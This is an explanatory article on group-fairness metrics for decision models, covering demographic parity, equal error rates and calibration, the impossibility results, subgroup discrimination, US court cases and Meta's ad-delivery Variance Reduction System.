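# How a System Can Pass Statistical Fairness Tests and Still Discriminate Against Subgroups

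## What group-fairness tests measure

Group-fairness tests are statistical checks on whether a decision system treats large groups of people alike. Banks, courts, employers and hospitals make decisions using statistical models that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, commit a crime, do a job well or develop a disease. An auditor checking such a model for discrimination usually begins by computing one number for each group, such as the share of women and the share of men who get a loan, and comparing the results. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual method, which is to fix a small number of groups, choose a statistical measure, and require it to be roughly equal across all of them. Researchers proposed several such criteria for educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s and had already shown by then that the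 criteria cannot all be met at once, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts.

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that a decision-maker may not use as a reason to treat people worse. A *group* is everyone who shares one value of that attribute. A *subgroup* is part of a group or the overlap of several, such as Black women. The *score* is the model's estimate of a person's chance of some outcome, and the *threshold* is the cut-off that turns the score into a decision. For example, a lender might approve everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%. The *label* is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict and that auditors test it against. The *base rate* is the share of a group for whom that outcome occurs.

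Labels are often stand-ins for what the decision-maker cares about. A court wants to know who will reoffend, but its data record only arrests, and many crimes don't lead to one. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the difference skews the arrest data, and the error enters both the model and any test that uses those data.

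### Three tests

In the formulas below, $A$ is a person's group, $S$ is the score, and $Y$ is the label, with $Y=1$ if the outcome occurs. $D$ is the decision, with $D=1$ if the system takes the action, such as approving a loan or flagging a defendant as high risk.

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, holds when the system makes the favourable decision at the same rate in every group:

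$$P(D=1 \mid A=a) = P(D=1 \mid A=b)$$

This formula does not include the label. As Weerts points out in *Group Fairness Metrics*, a system that predicts every outcome correctly will therefore fail the test whenever base rates differ between groups.

*Equal error rates*, which many papers call equalized odds, holds when the system makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. The false positive rate is the share of people with $Y=0$ for whom the system nonetheless decides $D=1$. The false negative rate is the share of people with $Y=1$ for whom it decides $D=0$, and the true positive rate is whatever remains of that 100%. The test requires both

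$$P(D=1 \mid Y=0, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=0, A=b)$$

$$P(D=0 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(D=0 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

*Calibration* concerns the score and not the decision. Among people with a score of 30%, the outcome should occur for 30%, and this should hold within each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ and every group } a$$

Some authors, including Chouldechova, require only that a given score correspond to the same frequency in every group, even if that frequency differs from the score. Either version is useful in practice because, without it, a score of 30% could mean a 20% chance for men and a 40% chance for women, which would give anyone using the score a reason to treat men and women with the same score differently.

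*Precision*, or positive predictive value, is closely related to calibration but applies to decisions. It is the share of people with $D=1$ for whom the outcome occurs, such as the share of approved borrowers who repay. Calibrated scores don't guarantee equal precision across groups, as the following example shows.

### One lender, two groups

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In the first group 60 applicants would repay, and in the second 40 would. The lender approves 60 people in the first group, of whom 50 repay, and 40 in the second, of whom 30 repay. A *confusion matrix* sorts the members of each group by decision and outcome:

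| | Approved, repays (true positive) | Refused, would repay (false negative) | Approved, defaults (false positive) | Refused, would default (true negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Second group | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

A real lender could not fill in the two columns for refused applicants, because it never finds out whether they would have repaid. An auditor who has the full matrix can compute all the usual measures.

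| Measure | Calculation | First group | Second group | Gap | Group the lender seems to favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 60% | 40% | 20 points | First |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 83.3% | 75% | 8.3 points | First |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 25% | 16.7% | 8.3 points | First |
| Precision | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 83.3% | 75% | 8.3 points | Second |
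| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all applicants | 80% | 80% | None | Neither |

The lender makes exactly ten mistakes of each kind in each group, but which group seems favoured still depends on the denominator. The first group has a large advantage in approval rates and a smaller one in error rates. Treating the error rates as an advantage, though, means assuming that a loan benefits someone who will default on it, even though default brings fees and a damaged credit record. Precision favours the second group, since a quarter of its loans go bad, against a sixth of the first group's. An auditor could take this as a sign that the lender was laxer with the second group.

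The scores behind these decisions might look like this, with a threshold of 50% for everybody:

| Score | First group: applicants (of whom repay) | Second group: applicants (of whom repay) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 (36) | 10 (9) |
| 70% | 20 (14) | 30 (21) |
| 30% | 30 (9) | 20 (6) |
| 10% | 10 (1) | 40 (4) |

Scores match actual repayment rates in both groups, so the lender passes calibration while failing demographic parity, equal error rates and equal precision. It also applies the same approval threshold to everyone. Precision is lower in the second group only because more of its approved borrowers have scores of 70% rather than 90%. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this problem *infra-marginality*. A group's precision may be lower because the lender set a lower threshold for it or merely because its base rate is lower, and we can't tell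 which from precision alone.

### Why the tests conflict

The lender cannot remove all of these gaps by working harder on the model, short of perfecting it. Chouldechova derives the reason from the confusion matrix. Write $p$ for a group's base rate, PPV for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Among approved applicants, defaulters stand to repayers in the ratio $(1-\text{PPV})$ to PPV. Multiplying the number of approved repayers by that ratio gives the number of approved defaulters, and dividing by the number of all defaulters in the group gives the false positive rate:

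$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The false positive rate is 1.5 × 0.2 × 0.833, or 25%, for the first group and 0.667 × 0.333 × 0.75, or 16.7%, for the second. Suppose the lender improves its predictions for the second group until precision and the true positive rate both match the first group's 83.3%. Only the first factor still differs between the groups. The second group's false positive rate falls to 11.1%, which widens the gap from 8 percentage points to 14. If the lender instead gives the second group the first group's error rates, precision for the second group drops to 69%.

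Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They show that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the model can predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is calibration within each group. The other two, called *balance* conditions, require that people for whom the outcome occurs have the same average score in both groups, and that people for whom it does not occur also have the same average score in both groups.

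A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate. If repayers have the average score $y$ and defaulters the average score $x$, then $p = py + (1-p)x$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Two groups with the same $x$ and the same $y$ must therefore have the same $p$, unless $x=0$ and $y=1$, which is perfect prediction. In the lending example, repayers' scores average 75% in the first group and 62.5% in the second, and defaulters' scores average 37.5% and 25%. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only where prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

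Demographic parity also conflicts with the other two tests. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, when base rates differ, no imperfect score with any predictive value can satisfy even two of the three tests across the whole range of scores. A lender can still equalise approvals at a single point by using a different threshold for each group. In the example, lowering the second group's threshold to 20% raises its approvals to 60, but 14 of the 20 new borrowers default. Demographic parity and equal error rates are compatible when base rates are equal, so *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommends tackling the social causes of unequal base rates.

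Even if base rates were equal, passing a list of tests would not prove that a system is fair. In their main theorem, Matsui Smola and Smola treat a fairness test as a comparison of two group averages. They prove that however many such tests a system passes, it will fail another if the groups' data differ at all, so adding one more metric cannot complete the list. This standard is severe because it counts every statistical difference between groups as potential unfairness, including differences nobody would object to.

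The conflict became public in 2016 with COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica journalists compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. They reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that 45% of Black defendants with no new arrest had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants with none. Among defendants who were arrested again, 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants had a low score. (Here $D=1$ is a warning flag, so a false positive harms the defendant.) Northpointe replied that precision was similar for the two races, and in ProPublica's own tables it was 63% for Black and 59% for white defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*,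 concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. The unequal error rates and similar precision are compatible because the groups had different base rates, which Chouldechova puts at 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants. By her identity, if precision and false negative rates were equal, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Removing that gap while keeping precision equal would have meant giving low scores to about 70% of Black reoffenders. The base rates are unreliable, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing mistake that had raised the overall two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

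Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the impossibility theorems mainly reveal conflicts between criteria that were poor to begin with. They think a decision-maker should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. The lender in the example appears to do this, but whether it does depends on how accurate its scores are for different people within each group, which none of the figures so far measures.

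### What an average leaves open

Each of the three tests constrains an average, taken over a whole group or over a slice of it, such as its repayers or its members with a score of 30%. None of them constrains how errors are distributed among the people in that average. In the example above, the lender refuses ten of the 40 people in the second group who would repay. If those ten live in one district and the other 30 live elsewhere, every number in the tables stays the same. The group's true positive rate is still 75%, but it is 100% for repayers outside the district and zero for repayers inside it. The scores are also still calibrated for the group as a whole, because the proportion of people who repay at each score hasn't changed. Yet six of the ten have a score of 30% and four a score of 10%, although all of them would repay.

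*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) makes this objection to demographic parity and gives examples in which parity holds but individuals are still treated blatantly unfairly. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) extends the objection to statistical definitions of fairness in general, which it says "promise essentially nothing about how an individual person will be treated".

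A lender could produce the pattern on purpose. If it wants no customers in the district and knows that auditors compare only group totals, it can refuse everyone there and approve enough people elsewhere for the totals to pass. It could also make its scores too coarse to distinguish good risks from bad, or concentrate refusals on one combination of protected attributes, which Kearns and colleagues call *fairness gerrymandering*.

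Carelessness can also produce these numbers. For example, people in the district may rarely use banks, and the lender's model may leave out the rent payments that would have shown which of them are reliable. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that designers who neglect an important predictor can discriminate through "inexperience rather than malice", and Kearns and colleagues make the same point about gerrymandering.

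American constitutional law prohibits government agencies from acting with a discriminatory purpose, while employment and housing statutes can also prohibit unjustified effects that nobody intended. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a company's high-school diploma requirement, regardless of the company's motive, because it kept Black employees from promotion and had little to do with the work. An auditor could show the harm to the district's refused applicants using the lender's decisions and reliable evidence of who would have repaid, but would need evidence of how the lender came to build its model that way to prove a discriminatory purpose.

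## Checking a system that passes demographic parity

Demographic parity is the easiest of the three tests to run. An auditor needs to know only which group each person belongs to and what the system decided, not how the decisions turned out. Because the test uses only this information, a lender that has to approve 50 of a group's 100 applicants can pass by approving any 50 of them.

Dwork and colleagues give three examples of how a system can satisfy demographic parity and still be unfair. In one, *reduced utility*, a minority's culture steers its most talented students toward engineering and its less talented ones toward finance, while the majority's culture does the reverse. An employer that knows only the majority's habits recruits economics graduates from both groups. It can hire the same share of each group and still end up with the majority's strongest candidates and the minority's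 weakest. The employer intends no harm, but it errs by ignoring group membership, because an economics degree suggests more talent in the majority and less in the minority.

*Subset targeting* can be malicious. Suppose two groups are equally large, and an advertiser shows an ad to 100 members of the first who probably want the product and to 100 members of the second who almost certainly don't. Both groups see the ad at the same rate. If 30 people from the first group click and only one from the second does, the advertiser can offer worse terms to everyone who clicks, and 30 of those 31 people will be from the first group.

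The remaining example is the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, in which a decision-maker picks unqualified members of a group to justify excluding the group later.

### A bad record made on purpose

Suppose the lender from the previous section now approves 50 applicants from each group, which meets demographic parity exactly. In the first group, 60 of 100 applicants would repay, and the lender picks 50 of those 60. In the second group, 40 of 100 would repay, but the lender picks all 50 from the 60 who would default. The table compares the resulting records with those from two other ways of choosing 50 people from the second group.

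| Who gets the 50 loans | Repaid | Defaulted | Repayment rate on record | Reliable applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group: reliable applicants | 50 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| Second group: only defaulters | 0 | 50 | 0% | 40 |
| Second group: a random half | 20 | 30 | 40% | 20 |
| Second group: every reliable applicant, then ten others | 40 | 10 | 80% | 0 |

The real difference between the groups is 20 percentage points, but the lender's records show 100. The 40 reliable applicants in the second group have no repayment records because they never got a loan. If the lender trains its next model on these records, the model will predict that nobody in the second group repays, and the lender can show a regulator accurate figures that seem to justify refusing all of them. Checking precision would make refusal seem even more justified, because the lender would appear to have been too generous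 to the second group.

A lender that did this would lose money on 50 loans, and Dwork and colleagues call the practice "senseless". In a more plausible version they describe, auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates, but the firms take less care to invite the strongest ones. Ignorance can have a similar effect. *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (Foulds and Pan, 2020) quotes a warning by Moritz Hardt and colleagues that a system may accept qualified people from one group and random people from another when it has little data about the second. In the table, random selection leaves a gap of 60 points in the lender's records, three times the real gap.

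An auditor can check whether the lender chose carefully in each group without waiting to see who repays. Within each group, the auditor compares approved applicants with refused ones, using the information the lender had at the time. If the lender chose carefully, the approved applicants should have clearly stronger applications. If their applications are no stronger, the lender was choosing more or less at random, and if they are weaker, the lender needs to explain why. The comparison fails if the lender never collected the information that would distinguish good risks from bad in that group.

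The "Catalog of Evils", an appendix to Dwork and colleagues' paper, lists six practices, including the self-fulfilling prophecy. A parity test can detect several of the others in their crudest form, such as openly giving a protected group worse outcomes or cutting off business with a segment of the population in which the group is over-represented. Those practices lower the group's approval rate unless the lender approves more of its members elsewhere. Parity does not prevent *reverse tokenism*, in which a bank refuses one outstanding majority applicant so that, whenever a minority applicant complains, it can point to someone obviously better qualified whom it also refused. The bank loses one good customer and the majority's approval rate barely changes, yet the bank can use the same example to answer every complaint.

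### Protecting a group but not its parts

In another example from Dwork and colleagues, an advertiser wants to single out people with AIDS. The rules protect people with HIV, so the advertiser must select HIV-positive and HIV-negative people at equal rates. The paper gives no figures, but suppose there are 1,000 HIV-negative people and 100 HIV-positive people, five of whom have AIDS. If the advertiser selects those five and 50 of the HIV-negative people, it satisfies parity by selecting 5% of each group, and it has selected everyone with AIDS.

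It can show its advertisement to the 55 selected people, or it can refuse to do business with them and shut out everyone with AIDS while losing 5% of its HIV-negative customers. Parity conceals who has HIV, since 9.1% of the selected people are HIV-positive, the same proportion as in the whole population. But AIDS is 20 times as common among the selected people as in the population.

The size of the part that a decision-maker can exclude depends on the approval rate. Let $r$ be the approval rate for the whole group and $q$ the subgroup's share of the group. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the approval rates inside and outside the subgroup, then

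$$r = q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_2$$

Since $r_2$ cannot exceed 100%, $r_1$ can be zero whenever $q \le 1-r$. Parity therefore protects subgroups less as favourable decisions become rarer. A lender that approves half of a group can refuse everyone in any subgroup that makes up half of the group or less. An employer that hires 5% of female applicants can exclude 95% of them from consideration and still match its hiring rate for men.

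### Favourable totals in court

Two employers have defended themselves before the US Supreme Court with group totals that looked good. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), the company had refused to consider Ida Phillips for an assembly trainee job because it didn't accept women with pre-school-age children, though it hired men with children that age. Women made up 70–75% of the applicants for the job and 75–80% of the people hired, so the company hired female applicants at between 1 and 1.7 times the rate of male applicants. The lower courts saw no bias against women in these numbers. The Supreme Court held that the company could not have one hiring policy for mothers and another for fathers, and sent the case back to let it try to show that young children interfered more with women's work than with men's.

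The selection process in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) began with a written test that employees had to pass to become permanent welfare supervisors. To choose among those who passed, Connecticut considered their work records, recommendations and seniority, and applied what an appeals court described as an affirmative-action programme.

| | Candidates | Passed the test | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
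| Black | 48 | 26 (54.2%) | 11 (22.9%) |
| White | 259 | 206 (79.5%) | 35 (13.5%) |

Black candidates passed the test at 68% of the white rate. Under the four-fifths guideline, which Foulds and Pan describe, federal agencies generally took a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. But Connecticut promoted Black candidates at 1.7 times the white rate. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the promotion totals were no defence, because Title VII, the federal employment-discrimination statute, protects individuals, and promoting 11 Black employees did nothing for the 22 whom the test had eliminated. The dissenting justices replied that the plaintiffs had relied on group statistics, so the employer should be able to answer with them too. The majority's position gives an auditor a reason to check every stage that can eliminate someone, as well as the final result.

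A federal agency is unlikely to pursue a case like *Teal* in late 2026. *Teal* was about disparate impact, meaning a neutral rule that hurts one group more than another without adequate justification. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement against disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job-discrimination complaints, then told its staff to close by the end of September any pending complaints that relied on it. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Employees can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991 and a president cannot repeal a statute by order. The order doesn't affect cases like *Phillips*, which was about openly treating mothers and fathers differently.

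### Arbitrary choices within a group

Most developers who enforce parity don't want to exclude anyone. They add a parity requirement when they train a model and use the resulting model. Foulds and Pan describe doing this by first measuring the uncorrected model's accuracy, then searching for the settings that give the best fairness score while keeping accuracy above a chosen minimum, such as 95% of the original. The accuracy and fairness scores that guide this search don't show which individuals gained or lost.

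Suppose the lender originally approved 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second, and now decides to approve 50 in each. It loses the least expected accuracy by dropping ten of the 20 people in the first group with a score of 70% and adding ten of the 20 in the second group with a score of 30%. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten people out of 20. Every choice satisfies parity and has the same expected accuracy, so two equally good models could choose entirely different sets of ten.

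In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) found that models with real fairness corrections made conflicting decisions about the same people, even when the models had similar accuracy and similar group-fairness scores. The corrections could make the conflict worse than in uncorrected models. The paper recommends combining the predictions of many models so that a person's result depends less on chance variation in one training run.

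Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) found in *Reranking Individuals* that common fairness corrections often change how people are ranked within each group as well as between groups. If a model is biased against women, that is a reason to move women up relative to men, but it doesn't explain why one woman should overtake another. Sometimes there may be a good explanation, such as the original model having misjudged which women were best qualified. An auditor can compare the rankings before and after the correction, ask the developer to explain changes within a group, and retrain the model several times to see whose decision changes.

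### Meta's advertising system

Meta enforces a form of parity on a large scale. In June 2022 the US government sued the company, alleging that its algorithms used protected characteristics to help decide who saw housing advertisements (Justice Department, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* case page). Meta settled, paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that Meta launched the system for US housing advertisements in January 2023 and extended it to job and credit advertisements that October.

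The system compares two distributions. The *eligible ratio* is a group's share of all the advertising that the advertiser's chosen audience saw on Meta in the previous 30 days. The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of the showings, or *impressions*, of this particular advertisement. Meta calculates the difference separately for sex and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes:

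$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left| \text{eligible ratio}_g - \text{delivery ratio}_g \right|$$

If the eligible audience is half men and half women but men receive only 40% of impressions, the variance is 10%, because Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

Advertisements compete in an automatic auction for each free slot a user has. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), an advertisement's value in the auction is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. The Variance Reduction System raises or lowers the bid. It receives a numerical summary of the user's past behaviour and the latest variance figures, but not the user's sex or race. It has learned from simulations which kinds of user to favour when a group is falling behind.

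That design can still allow unequal treatment within groups. When an advertisement is reaching too few Black users, a Black user whose online behaviour is unusual for that group may not get the boost. The auction also still uses the estimated chance of a response, so among users with the same boost, the advertisement tends to go to those whom Meta expects to click. The system also doesn't protect combinations of race and sex. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a separate controller for each attribute, with equal votes and no boost if they tie. Suppose an advertisement reaches too few Black people and too few men. Both controllers should vote to boost it for a Black man, but they should disagree for a Black woman, so she gets no boost even if Black women are seeing the advertisement least of all. Ebadolahi (2025),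 in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, criticises the system for ignoring combinations, as well as traits such as disability and national origin. Meta acknowledges that combinations are a harder problem, partly because of the demographic data they would require.

The system works by the settlement's own measure. In a two-week trial at Meta, the share of housing advertisements with a variance above 10% fell by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The settlement requires Meta to keep variance within 10% for 91.7% of larger housing advertisements by sex and 81% by race. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta pays to review its compliance, found that Meta exceeded these targets in the first reporting period and that Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse used aggregated figures supplied by Meta, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but is weak evidence about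 who saw the advertisements.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside. They bought pairs of identical advertisements for products such as golf, hair care and university courses, and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on. They ran 36 pairs for 24 hours each, with a budget of $20 per advertisement. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. This result is somewhat circular, because Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios and estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with the system on. Their test therefore shows that the system pulls very different advertisements toward a common racial mix, but not that Meta chose the right mix.

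The tests also showed that the system reached its target partly by showing advertisements to fewer people. Switching it on reduced the average audience for an advertisement by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. For the hair-care advertisement, which normally goes disproportionately to Black women, four of the six comparisons showed *levelling down*, in which fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement. Six comparisons of one advertisement can't establish how common levelling down is, but the settlement permits it because its targets don't prevent the total audience from shrinking.

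Imana and colleagues identify two other ways in which Meta could meet the targets without giving people equal access. The targets count impressions rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly equal. They also give each advertisement the same weight, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, exempting the largest 19%, as the race target would allow, would leave 79% of impressions outside the system. Imana and colleagues calculated what the rules permit, and don't claim that Meta exempts large advertisers.

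The system seems to do less where Meta applies it voluntarily. When the researchers labelled the hair-care advertisement as housing, 43–44% of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% with no label. An auditor who knew only that Meta had extended the system to job advertisements could easily have assumed that those advertisements met the housing standard.

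Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method. They divided the same $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and ran a separate campaign for each group. In most comparisons, these campaigns reached more people of each race and each sex than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. The smaller audiences therefore resulted from how Meta chose to reach parity, and other methods could avoid them. Court oversight of the settlement was to run until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department.

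Meta objects that parity's baseline ignores how interested people are, so equalising impressions may replace job advertisements people want with ones they don't. Meta also concedes that women may express less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models. Ebadolahi suggests that platforms ask users what they want to see and act on the answers, which would avoid treating past clicks as a settled preference.

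### The case for parity

Dwork and colleagues reject parity as a general definition of fairness but concede that it neutralises *redundant encodings*, meaning other data that reveal a protected attribute. A lender that deletes race from its records can often infer it from addresses or shopping habits, sometimes without realising. Their paper cites an informal study that predicted whether men were gay from the declared preferences of their male friends, so deleting a man's own answer would not have hidden his orientation. An auditor who checks for parity doesn't need to find every clue, because if the clues lead the system to approve one group less often, the approval rates will differ. When parity holds exactly, knowing that someone was approved gives no information about which group they belong to.

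Demographic parity also doesn't depend on the label. Foulds and Pan give the example of St George's, a medical school in London that built a program to screen applicants in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Its developers adjusted the program until its scores correlated more than 90% with the human selection panel's, and it copied the panel's bias against women and ethnic minorities. Suppose a panel like this one interviews 60% of men and 40% of equally able women. If an auditor uses the panel's decisions as the label, a program that copies them perfectly has an error rate of zero for both men and women, and only comparing interview rates reveals the 20-point gap.

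Foulds and Pan also offer two replies to the counterexamples. The first is that auditors can protect subgroups by naming them as groups in their own right. The second is that most people who adopt parity do so in good faith and would not choose unqualified applicants on purpose. This reply is less convincing, because people who don't know which applicants are qualified may choose at random, which does much of the same damage.

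They also argue that when nobody can tell whether a gap is unjust, a decision-maker should usually remove it if doing so reduces accuracy only slightly. If removing the gap is a mistake, it harms the advantaged group, which can bear the harm more easily than the disadvantaged group could bear an unjust gap. This argument assumes that the extra people chosen from the disadvantaged group benefit, which is reasonable for an interview or a housing advertisement but doubtful for a loan that the borrower will probably fail to repay.

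## Checking a system with equal error rates

The lender that gave all its second-group loans to future defaulters passed demographic parity, but it would fail a test of equal error rates, because that test depends on who would repay. The lender's true positive rate is 83% in the first group and zero in the second.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the test to fix flaws in demographic parity. A perfect predictor always passes, so the test doesn't penalise a company for predicting correctly. To pass, a company whose model works well only for the majority must either improve its predictions for the minority or accept worse ones for the majority. This choice gives it a reason to collect better data, but accepting worse predictions for the majority doesn't help the minority. The paper also defines a weaker test, *equal opportunity*, which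 requires only equal true positive rates. A developer can pass either test without retraining the model, by setting a different threshold for each group and sometimes adding a random element.

### Errors that fall on one subgroup

Suppose a court uses a system that flags defendants as high risk. Two groups each include 1,000 people who would not reoffend, and the system wrongly flags 200 of these people in each group. In the first group, the mistakes are spread evenly across young and older people. In the second, everyone wrongly flagged is young.

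| People who would not reoffend | Number | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, young | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| First group, older | 750 | 150 | 20% |
| **First group, total** | **1,000** | **200** | **20%** |
| Second group, young | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| Second group, older | 750 | 0 | 0% |
| **Second group, total** | **1,000** | **200** | **20%** |

The false negative rates could also match, so the system could pass the whole test. Yet a young person who would stay out of trouble is four times as likely to be flagged in the second group as in the first.

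If a group's false positive rate is $f$ and a subgroup makes up a share $q$ of the group's non-reoffenders, the subgroup's false positive rate can be as high as $f/q$, capped at 100%. At a group rate of 20%, the system could wrongly flag every non-reoffender in a subgroup that makes up a fifth or less of the group's non-reoffenders. Lowering the group's rate to 2% would protect the 250 young people fairly well, since their rate could not exceed 8%, but the system could still wrongly flag everyone in a subgroup of 20.

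Equalising the error rates can concentrate the mistakes in one subgroup. Suppose the system flagged 260 non-reoffenders in the second group, 200 young and 60 older. Raising that group's threshold clears the flagged people with the lowest scores first. If those are the 60 older people, the group reaches its 20% target while all 200 young people stay flagged.

An auditor can find the problem by calculating each group's error rates by age. Some difference between young and older people would be unsurprising, because age helps predict reoffending. But the developer would need to explain why young non-reoffenders are misclassified so much more often in one group than in the other.

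### Two lenders with identical results

That check works only if the auditor thinks of age and has the data. Hardt and colleagues prove there is a further problem that more data may not solve. They call a test *oblivious* if it uses only the scores or decisions, the labels and people's group membership. Demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are all oblivious.

Their proof compares two situations, which we can imagine as two lenders. The *profiling lender* looks at applicants' financial activity, then adds or subtracts points for the language they speak at home. Language indicates which group an applicant belongs to but is otherwise unrelated to repayment. The *wealth lender* looks only at wealth. In its market, repayment depends on wealth alone, and one group is richer than the other.

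Let $A$ be $+1$ for half the applicants and $-1$ for the other half, and let $Y$ be $+1$ for people who repay and $-1$ for people who default. In the profiling lender's market, 88% of the $+1$ group repay and 12% of the $-1$ group do. Financial activity, $X$, equals $Y$ plus random noise from a standard bell curve. Bayes' rule then gives an applicant's chance of repaying:

$$P(Y=1 \mid A=a, X=x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(a+x)}}$$

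The most accurate score is therefore $A+X$, which uses group membership directly. For the wealth lender, Hardt and colleagues give wealth, $W$, the same distribution as $A+X$ within each group and set the chance of repaying at $1/(1+e^{-2w})$. The most accurate score is then $W$, and scores, labels and groups have the same joint distribution at both lenders.

If both lenders approve everyone with a score above zero, each approves 97.7% of reliable applicants in the $+1$ group and 50% in the $-1$ group. Each also approves 50% of future defaulters in the $+1$ group and 2.3% in the $-1$ group. An oblivious test must pass both lenders or fail both. But when two people have the same financial activity, $x=0$, the profiling lender estimates an 88% chance of repayment for the one in the $+1$ group and 12% for the one in the $-1$ group. The wealth lender always gives equally wealthy people the same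 score.

Subtracting $A$ from the score equalises the error rates, but it affects the two lenders differently. The profiling lender would ignore language and judge people on financial activity alone, while the wealth lender would start giving different scores to equally wealthy people from different groups. Whether the wealth lender should do so depends partly on why one group is richer, which we can't learn from the test results.

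Even an auditor who has all the features may not be able to tell the cases apart from statistics alone, because the data could fit either account of what causes repayment. The auditor has to ask what each feature means and why it predicts the outcome. Hardt and colleagues still defend oblivious tests, because companies often keep their models and training data secret and interpreting features involves subjective judgements.

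### Withholding information at random

Calibration and equal error rates generally conflict when base rates differ, so a lender might try to keep calibration and equalise only one kind of error. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that this is often possible, but that the lender's best method is to choose some people at random and ignore what it knows about them.

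In the lending example from the first section, repayers had an average score of 75% in the first group and 62.5% in the second. Suppose the lender wants these averages to match but cannot improve its predictions for the second group. It must make its predictions for the first group worse. It picks first-group applicants at random and replaces each of their scores with the group's base rate, 60%. The scores stay calibrated, because about 60% of a random sample will repay. The share of people whose scores it must replace is

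$$\alpha = \frac{75-62.5}{75-60} = \frac{5}{6}$$

Five-sixths of the first group now have a score of 60% regardless of their own records. That is above the lender's 50% threshold, so the lender approves all of them. Approvals rise from 60 to about 93 out of 100 in the first group and stay at 40 in the second. Among future defaulters, the gap between the groups' average scores grows from 12.5 to 31.25 percentage points. The lender has passed its chosen test by making random changes that help the group it already approved more often.

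The strange result for approvals arises because Pleiss and colleagues equalise average scores, whereas the lender decides using a threshold. Their theorem is about the scores, and it shows that no other calibrated method can meet the constraint with lower error if the lender starts with the best available calibrated predictions. They call their solution "fundamentally unsatisfactory" because few doctors or judges would accept randomly choosing whose risk estimate to replace, and they suggest that developers may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

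### Lowering the rate by adding people

A group's false positive rate can also fall without any change in how the system treats the people already in it. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who begin to enforce minor drug laws mainly against Black people. Most of the new defendants pose little risk of violence, so courts release them before trial, which lowers the false positive rate for Black defendants as a group.

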